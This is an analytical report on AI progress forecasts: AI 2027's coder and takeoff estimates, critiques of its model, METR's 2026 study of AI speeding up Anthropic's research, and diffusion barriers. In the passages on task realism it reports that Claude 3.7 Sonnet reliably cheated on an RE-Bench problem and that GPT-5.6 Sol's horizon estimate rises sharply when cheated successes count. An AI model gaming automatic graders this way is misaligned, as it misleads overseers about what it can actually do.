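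Adding Lifland's 42.5 months to the middle of 2026 gives early 2030. The sum is a rough guide that understates the true median of the total, because each gap could turn out far longer than expected but only a little shorter. The simulation still gave an earlier date, December 2028, because it assumed AI would speed up research along the way.

The professional forecasters differed most over vague instructions and missing tests. They noted that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that improves its work by repeatedly checking a score could struggle when nobody has written a scoring program. Lifland expected skills from long, well-specified projects to carry over to vaguer ones, but said progress on benchmarks had repeatedly impressed him more than its effects on real work. His 80% range for this gap ran from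 less than a month to 45 months.

The professionals' median for the whole method was 2032. They added about a year for events outside the model. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* lists their reasons, which include government intervention, setbacks at leading companies and the possibility that companies won't make superhuman coders their top priority.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that forecasters are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply conceded that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence, but argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding. The row for "anything else" is meant to allow for this problem. Jurkovic gave it three months and the professionals nearly fifteen, which suggests that the time needed to cross unidentified gaps is very uncertain.

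### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment at the time, and the AI Futures Project published *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* in December. The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but rejected the conclusion that the model was bad.

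titotal's main target was the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then n doublings take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

However large n becomes, the answer never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The formula stops making sense after that point, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number.

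The accelerating curve also depends little on what AI can do today. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but on this curve they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a tiny horizon should have a much longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example. It also confirms that the date depends mostly on the doubling time and the 10% figure, and the 10% figure was a guess.

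titotal thought that the forecast offered little reason to expect such a curve. One of its arguments was that companies were releasing new models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make past progress look faster than it really was, and the team dropped the argument. Lifland conceded that the reasoning had been "underdeveloped", but after working on it further he decided that he should have given acceleration more than 45%.

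He now relies on two arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, as METR's researchers had also written. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon's growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The second is that long projects depend on skills such as planning, breaking up a task and noticing mistakes. Someone who can use these skills on a four-month project can probably use them on an eight-month one, whereas going from one minute to two may require new specialist knowledge.

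The first argument depends on measuring tasks by how long they take a person. An infinite horizon means only that the AI succeeds often enough at any task a person could do, however long the person would need. But the argument doesn't establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. Lifland admits that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, and his experience of programming suggests that acceleration becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months. titotal doubts the second argument because AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones.

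The simulation also left out uncertainty in two inputs. Every run used a starting horizon of exactly 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars, and every accelerating run used exactly 10%. Lifland had already added a range for the 10% figure in a May 2025 update, which the team publicised only later. The AI Futures Project thought a range for the starting horizon would make little difference.

The most damaging test was to run the model backwards. titotal found that it implied AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times its normal speed, as though AI had been slowing researchers down. The cause was a bug that made the code give a speedup of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, when it should have given 1.87. Fixing it made the first method's median about nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit METR's past data much better, although the group admitted that this was partly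 luck because nobody had checked the fit before publication. The steady curve fitted the earliest models worse.

titotal then showed how little the past data could settle. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, matched METR's results almost equally well. By 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed with it. It defended its many parameters on the grounds that leaving out an important factor would only force readers to adjust for it by intuition.

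The second method was weak in a different way, because its simulation did not use the S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench. Instead, Lifland and Jurkovic entered their own ranges for the saturation date, which they said the curve had informed. They had also guessed the highest possible score. The group defended using judgement but accepted that it had connected the parts of the method badly.

A widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons also did not come from the model. It was a simplified illustration, and the team later found a bug in that too. The team apologised and said that a typical run of the real model would have shown lower horizons in 2025, so new results would have looked even better for the model.

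Lifland's May update, prompted partly by another critic, Peter Johnson, made a larger correction. The original model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely. The update allowed for discoveries becoming harder to make, which alone added 13 months to the first method's forecast. Together with the bug fix and smaller changes, this moved the median date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

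titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on such a model and should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed with the second part. But he pointed out that someone deciding whether to go to law school is relying on some view of when AI will transform the profession, even if she never writes down a number. That is a good argument for making forecasts. It does not justify much confidence in a forecast whose median moved by more than two years when other people checked it.

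### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model. Its first milestone is the automated coder. Unlike the superhuman coder, the automated coder does not have to be 30 times faster than the best engineer.

The old method plotted the time horizon mainly against time. The new one uses effective compute, which combines the compute used in training with improvements in software. If a company doubles its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. The model estimates how much effective compute the chosen time horizon requires, then projects when a leading company will have it.

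This separates what AI needs from how fast companies can supply it. Shortages of chips, money, energy or researchers can slow growth in effective compute, while AI that helps with research can speed it up. The old model treated researchers' work as the only input to better software. The new one also includes the compute they need for experiments, so adding programmers can't speed up progress without limit.

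The faster-than-exponential curve remains, in a new form. Each doubling of the time horizon requires d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. Lifland's middle estimate for d is 0.92, so all future doublings together would require 1/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5, times as many tenfold increases as the next doubling alone.

He chose a d of 0.92 partly by judgement. When he estimated how much harder it is to go from one hour to four hours than from one week to four weeks, his answers implied a d of about 0.93. The same comparison between weeks and years implied 0.7. The whole path to an infinite horizon is as long as about 14 current doublings at 0.93, but only about three at 0.7. He rejected 0.7 because it fitted past data badly, but he has little evidence about horizons that no AI has reached.

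With Lifland's middle settings, the new model dates the superhuman coder about five years later than the old model's accelerating path did. He attributes about two of those years to a smaller assumed benefit from using AI in research. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiments, and revised estimates of the horizon trend account for about one year each. Most of the change therefore came from revising the model, and only a small part came from new data.

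The predicted date still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo tried a steady exponential with his other settings unchanged, the automated coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the steady exponential gave a date of 2030. He prefers the accelerating curve on theoretical grounds, but doubts that the recent speedup is evidence for it. Progress on other benchmarks sped up too, and he thinks the more likely cause is that companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which they cannot keep doing at the same pace.

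### Whether the tasks stand for real work

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that every task in METR's original set had an automatic scoring program. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. But an engineer at an AI company often has to work out what a colleague wants or decide whether an odd result matters. An AI's time horizon on METR's tasks could double several times without the AI getting much better at either.

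METR rated how "messy" its tasks were, and Jurkovic compared AI progress on the messier and tidier ones. On tasks under an hour, AI's success rate on the messier ones in February 2025 matched its rate on the tidier ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months. If messiness delays progress by only about a year, the automated coder arrives later but the scenario doesn't change much. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so AI could lag further on real work.

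The gap is much larger outside programming. METR says that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Those in mathematics are similar to those in programming, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Anyone forecasting AI that does all office work has to account for these differences, most of which can be ignored when forecasting the automated coder.

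Automatic scoring also lets an AI cheat. Lifland and Jurkovic left one RE-Bench problem out of their forecast because Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on it reliably, and METR had not found instructions that stopped it. In 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11 hours if METR excluded successes that the model got by cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted them. The difference is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. The higher figure is also far above 16 hours, the point up to which METR considers its estimates reliable.

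Kokotajlo calls METR's trend the best single source of evidence, but is nervous about relying on it so heavily. He expected the cost of making longer tasks and timing people on them to force METR to give up by about 2027, perhaps just when forecasters most need to know whether growth is accelerating. He would rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI increases the work programmers get done, because it directly measures AI's effect inside a company. When he wrote this in December 2025, there was no reliable series of uplift measurements. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added evidence on uplift and revenue, which made the group somewhat more confident but barely changed its dates.

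## Estimating how fast one stage leads to the next

To estimate when the stages after the automated coder will arrive, a writer has to assume how much AI will speed up AI research. AI that helps with this research brings better AI sooner, and the better AI then helps more. *AI 2027* relies on this feedback loop for its fastest chapters. The scenario goes from the superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, although human researchers without AI would need more than a century, according to the forecast behind it.

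The main disagreements are about how much AI speeds up the work and whether that speedup will outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When the *AI 2027* team made its forecast, it had little evidence beyond small surveys and its own judgement. Better evidence became available in 2026, most of it from one company.

### The progress multiplier

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use a progress multiplier to measure how much AI helps a company improve its algorithms. The multiplier is how many times faster the company improves them than an otherwise identical company without AI would. *AI 2027* puts it at 1.5 for its fictional company in early 2026.

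Neither company is allowed to add much compute, so the multiplier applies only to software, which accounts for half of AI progress. A multiplier of 5 therefore makes overall progress about three times as fast.

Labour uplift is a separate measure of how many times more work staff get done with AI. Researchers who work five times as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run, so progress speeds up by less than five times. One company could truthfully report a labour uplift of 10, a progress multiplier of 3 and an overall speedup of 2, and a journalist could describe any of these as how much faster AI makes research.

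### From a coder to superintelligence in a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland split the path from the superhuman coder to superintelligence into three gaps. For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers would need to close it with a fixed stock of chips and no help from AI. They then divide that time by a multiplier that rises as AI improves.

Their version of SAR does the job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies of it for each human researcher it has. The next stage is a "superintelligent AI researcher". Its lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of their work. Superintelligence, the stage after that, has the same kind of lead in every cognitive task.

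| Gap | Human-only time (median) | 80% range | Multiplier at start and end | Time with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

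The four years in the top row apply only if the superhuman coder isn't already a SAR, which the forecast gives a 15% chance.

The division is simple to reproduce. Suppose the multiplier starts at a, ends at b, and rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress. A gap that would take humans T years then takes:

T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the last gap, this is 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln 8, or about 0.16 years (two months). AI crosses this gap fastest, even though it would take humans the longest, because by then research is running hundreds of times faster than humans could manage.

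The simulation puts the median date for superintelligence at April 2028, about a year after the coder arrives. Its 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Even this range is too narrow, because the simulation varies the human-only times but uses fixed values for the multipliers.

#### Where the human-only times come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland think humans would need about two years to get from coder to SAR if the AI lacks only some skills that a company can teach it without much more compute. They think humans would need about five years if teaching those skills takes much more compute, or if the company needs a scientific advance such as a way to learn from less data. They doubt the step would take decades, because researchers overcame many similar barriers in the decade after AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016.

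The 19 years in the middle row are calculated by assuming that, at the 2025 pace, it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to reach SAR. Total research effort therefore grows by half between those two points, from 10 years' worth to 15. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so effort has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes 19 years at the same pace.

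If the earlier step takes ten years instead of five, total effort doubles from 10 to 20 and then has to double twice more, to 80. The gap becomes 60 years instead of 19. A small change in the guess for one stage therefore causes a large change in the estimate for the next, which is why the ranges in the table get so wide.

#### Where the multipliers come from

The forecast estimates that the superhuman coder speeds up coding by about 100 times but research as a whole by only five, because people still have to choose the experiments and the experiments still take time to run. Most of the gain comes from using chips better. When a team can write its next experiment almost immediately, the company can give most of its chips to its best project without leaving them idle. Engineers can also test ideas on a smaller scale, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early. Kokotajlo and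 Lifland guessed a speedup for each of these, multiplied them to get 5.8, and rounded down to 5.

The same approach gave 417 for SAR, which they thought was too high. They tried two other methods, which gave 26 and 24, and settled on 25.

The calculation that gave 26 starts with staff who work 30 times as fast but have no more chips, so they have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour they work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that with a tenth of their compute they would work at about 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives a speedup of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having many more workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then reduced the result because copies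 of one AI would share blind spots.

The calculation that gave 24 starts with March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how much faster AI would progress if each colleague had 30 copies working at 30 times normal speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied the result by the same 2.5 for ability.

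They were surprised that the two results were so close, but the methods aren't independent. Both use a factor of 2.5 from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The jump from 25 to 250 comes from the same survey. Respondents thought a company with only its best researchers would make about three times as much progress as one with only median researchers, just from better judgement about experiments. Two such jumps multiply progress by about ten.

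Professional forecasters who made their own estimates expected somewhat slower progress. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years from coder to SAR, and three gave one year for the following gap. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The method is still useful for locating disagreements, since a sceptic can accept the 95 years and reject the multiplier of 250, or the other way round.

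### When acceleration sustains itself

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company that never buys another chip. Whenever they make the software more efficient, the same chips can do more research. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Researchers use a number called r to estimate whether software progress will speed up or slow down once AI does the research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much total effort as the last, but the AI also works twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress keeps accelerating on its own, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes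 longer.

In this simple model, every doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the later ones look like this:

| r | Second doubling | Sixth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 2 weeks |

The last three values have each been someone's best guess. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, estimated an r of 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their forecast implies an r of about 4. In a 2023 report, Davidson estimated a 65% chance that software alone could drive runaway progress once AI did all the research. He expected such progress to typically multiply effective compute by 100 to 1,000 before it ran out.

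An r of 1.2 is so close to 1 that a modest error would reverse the conclusion. An r of 4 leaves more room for error, but it depends on the guess that humans would need five years to get from a median AI researcher to SAR. Those five years would add about 0.6 of a doubling to total effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the advance to multiply the pace of progress by five, or about 2.3 doublings, and dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of roughly 4. If humans would need ten years instead, r is 2.3.

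They disagree with Davidson mainly about how to measure improvements in software. He measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old ones. They would also measure how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match the new ones, which they think could be far larger. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for this, but they think he should raise it further.

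This is a good reason to think that efficiency measurements miss something, but it doesn't provide a number to use instead. If an old algorithm could never match a new one, no experiment can measure how much compute the old one would need to match it. A forecaster who accepts the argument has to choose r largely by intuition.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, thought r was probably near or below 1 after allowing for the data and experiments that research requires. If it started above 1, they expected it to drop soon, before efficiency had grown tenfold. GATE, Epoch's model of AI and the economy, by default caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, while Davidson's default cap is a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low, but agree that r must fall as software approaches whatever limit exists.

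Progress can also speed up for a while when r is below 1. As the AI Futures Project explains, Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Research speeds up as AI takes over each task. Once all the tasks are automated, further acceleration has to come from improvements in the AI itself, and whether it continues depends on r. A company whose research has sped up could therefore be at the start of an explosion or partway through a temporary boost.

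### Compute and other bottlenecks

The most common objection to a fast takeoff is that research requires experiments as well as thinking. A company with a million automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips to run experiments on.

A version of this objection uses Amdahl's Law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI does half of the work ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the job takes 55% of the original time (0.5 + 0.05), which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would be only twice as fast.

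Economists often use a different formula, in which a company can partly make up for scarce chips with more labour:

progress = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

If a is 0.4, a labour uplift of 5 with no extra compute gives 5^0.4, or about 1.9 times the progress. This is close to the result from Amdahl's Law, but the two formulas diverge as AI improves. With this formula, a labour uplift of 100 gives about 6.3 times the progress, and larger uplifts give more, whereas Amdahl's Law limits the gain to 2 times in the example above.

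Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that bottlenecks matter, which is why their 100-fold speedup in coding becomes a fivefold speedup in research. But they reject the fixed limit that Amdahl's Law implies, because the law assumes that the company keeps doing the same work, and better researchers would do different work. If an AI picks experiments that are each four times as informative, the company learns four times as much from the same number of them, even if each still takes a week to run.

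This reply answers the argument for a strict limit, but the forecast then depends on how much better than the best humans an AI could become at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it could eventually be at least 1,000 times better. They say that skill varies a great deal among people and shows no sign of levelling off among the best, so it would be a coincidence if the best human were near the maximum possible. That makes some room for improvement likely, but a factor of 1,000 is much harder to support from a survey of eight people comparing colleagues with one another.

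One argument that talent matters as well as chips is that AI companies pay their top researchers enormous salaries. However, companies would also offer high pay if chips were the main constraint, because a researcher who wastes 5% less of a billion-dollar annual computing budget saves $50 million a year.

The disagreement is partly about the exponent in the economists' formula. The assumption that staff working 30 times as fast make seven times the progress implies an exponent of a little under 0.6. With an exponent of 0.4, the same staff would make only about four times the progress. Nobody has observed researchers working 30 times as fast with the same chips, so both exponents are extrapolations for large speedups, though small speedups became measurable in 2026.

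### Early signs from inside Anthropic

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and the amount of code was the easiest measure to collect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality.

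Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate what writing eight times as much code meant for research. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as useful as before and applied standard economic models, all of which gave an uplift of more than 2 for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed. The assumption about usefulness matters a great deal, because AI can write long programs where a person would write short ones.

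Another option is to ask staff how much AI speeds up their work. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic reported that its employees thought its Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the estimate and proposed a stricter reading, in which an uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would do as well without AI if its technical staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. People who say they are four times as productive may mean something much weaker, such as finishing their coding tasks in a quarter of the time.

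METR (2026) made a related criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also seen first-hand how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work.

In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The trial is now weak evidence about the tools, which have improved a lot since, but it still shows that self-reports can be unreliable. The developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5.

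In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in Claude's judgement could affect both the work and its assessment. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, extended the trend more than a year ahead from only six months of data. He estimated that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

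The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how much faster research becomes. If 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). AI can have a much larger effect by helping people with the work they still lead, so a low share is compatible with a large speedup. A high share can also bring only a small speedup if the remaining work delays everything else.

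### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The staff interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

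METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that including models Anthropic hadn't released raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could look like one sudden jump followed by progress at the old pace. Outsiders who track only released models could miss an acceleration for months.

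The estimate also depends on how an analyst interprets the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and account for part of the apparent doubling, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

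Even a real doubling may not extend to all kinds of work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned it might apply only to "well-specified" tasks that a program or a language model can grade. AI could still be improving at the old rate on messier tasks. Choosing good experiments is one of these, so this matters for forecasts of what happens after the automated coder.

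#### How much of the speedup came from AI

Faster progress supports the feedback assumption only if AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its guess that AI's share is about 80% applies to October 2026. Lifland and colleagues use a speedup of 1.7, which is roughly the baseline of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9.

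New kinds of model can also speed up progress without doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models probably can't explain much of METR's result, because companies introduced them in late 2024, within the period METR used for comparison. But Epoch AI's finding shows that a change in training methods can speed up progress, so a later change of that kind could have contributed to the doubling.

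Reports from Anthropic staff fit METR's guess. The Indian Express reports that employees who used the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. If these employees overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, the true figure would be about 8, but there is no reason to think the error has stayed the same size.

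Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar number by working backwards from METR's result. If compute grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. She then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which is the economists' formula with an exponent of 0.5. Labour uplift is therefore the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9. She raised this to about 10 because a company that has been progressing faster for months has already used up more of the easy ideas.

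Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full report, noted that her figure of 10 closely matched the employees' 12. The match is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because a wide range of staff reports would have seemed to fit. With an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.5, for example, a software speedup of 2.5 to 3 would require a labour uplift of about 10 to 16, even before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

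If her figure for software progress is right, it is also evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck objection. A company that could speed up only half of its research could never make software progress more than twice as fast. Either people at Anthropic now speed up more than half of the work, or they have got around the limit by choosing experiments better. The figure is still consistent with the economists' formula, which allows a speedup of 2.5 if labour uplift is large enough.

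#### What Anthropic kept private

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

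The reason he gave is plausible, but an earlier report shows why outside checks matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it said a figure above two was plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "about two" would have been more informative.

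The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra interprets METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

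#### Whether the speedup will compound

METR saw no evidence of a significant shortage of algorithmic ideas, chips or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speedup came from AI assisting human researchers.

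It is hard to estimate r from these results because the simple model of self-sustaining progress applies once AI does nearly all the research, while Anthropic is still in the period when automating one more task can give a temporary boost. Cotra warns that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after the study. But a company might also see a single doubling if r were 0.7 and it had recently handed most of its coding to AI.

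The next few sets of scores could help distinguish these possibilities. As ideas get harder to find, Anthropic needs a labour uplift that keeps rising just to continue progressing at twice the old rate. If its models keep improving but its pace stays near twice the old rate, diminishing returns are offsetting the extra help from the models. If its pace rises to three or four times the old rate without a matching increase in chips, the feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns.

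## Getting from a capable system to a changed economy

A company can build a very capable AI system without changing much outside its own offices. Before the system changes other people's jobs, someone has to turn it into a product, and employers have to trust it and reorganise around it. Physical work also requires machines. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and households, took decades for electricity. Critics often say that fast scenarios skip diffusion.

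*AI 2027* covers diffusion but puts most of it after superintelligence. In the story, software research inside one company produces superintelligence while the rest of the world is still much the same, and AI starts automating everything else only afterwards. Scott Alexander explains this choice in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* by contrasting it with what sceptics usually imagine, which is that AI gets slightly better, automates slightly more of the economy, including the chip factories, and then gets slightly better again, over decades.

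This order makes the story less vulnerable to the common objection that offices are slow to adopt AI. If the software feedback loop works, slow adoption of the AI of 2026 matters less, because a far more capable system will direct the later changes. But the story also depends on some fast ordinary diffusion. OpenBrain releases a cheap AI remote worker to the public in July 2027, and by October AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Superintelligence is still two months away, so ordinary employers have to make this change themselves.

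### The steps in between

A capable model has to get past at least eight obstacles before it can replace workers across an economy.

| Obstacle | Why it takes time | How *AI 2027* gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | A model that can do a task is not yet a service that customers can use | Startups target almost every white-collar profession in mid-2027, and Agent-5 later designs products itself |
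| Reliability | A rare error can cost more than the labour saved | By August 2027 OpenBrain claims to have fixed the made-up answers of earlier models |
| Tacit knowledge | Workers know things that nobody has written down | Agent-5 learns faster than any person, though some people stay better at niche skills for a short time |
| Organisation | Firms have built their routines around people | Consultants help firms adapt in 2027, and AI plans new factories from scratch in 2028 |
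| Liability and regulation | Someone has to get permits and answer for mistakes | Governments waive red tape in special economic zones |
| Power | Datacentres need power stations and grid connections | OpenBrain starts with 2 gigawatts and at least doubles that during 2026 |
| Chips | New chip factories take years to build | Supply grows at its normal rate, and better software gets more from each chip |
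| Robots | Few exist, and most cannot do useful work | Converted factories make a million a month by the end of 2028 |

Employers can need far more reliability than a successful demonstration suggests. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, the roboticist Melonee Wise says that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, so many industrial customers want 99.99% reliability. A line that runs around the clock with 99.99% reliability stops for about 53 minutes a year. With 99% reliability, it stops for more than 87 hours, which would cost over $50 million at $10,000 a minute. Wise says that Agility, a robot maker, had reached 99.99% in some specific applications but not with a general-purpose robot.

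Tacit knowledge is harder to measure. An experienced insurance clerk knows which garages inflate their bills and which company rules nobody follows. A model can't read this in a manual, although it might infer a lot from years of emails. In *AI 2027*, even Agent-5 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions. *AI 2027* suggests it could make up for this by having read every book on every subject and reasoning at length about each decision. That would help more in tax law than in a job where the important facts are about one office.

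### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning a tool that people can and should stay in control of. They expect its effects to arrive slowly. The term doesn't imply that the effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

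In a talk about the essay, Narayanan distinguished between AI methods, applications and adoption. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides on the essay add a stage of adaptation after early adoption.

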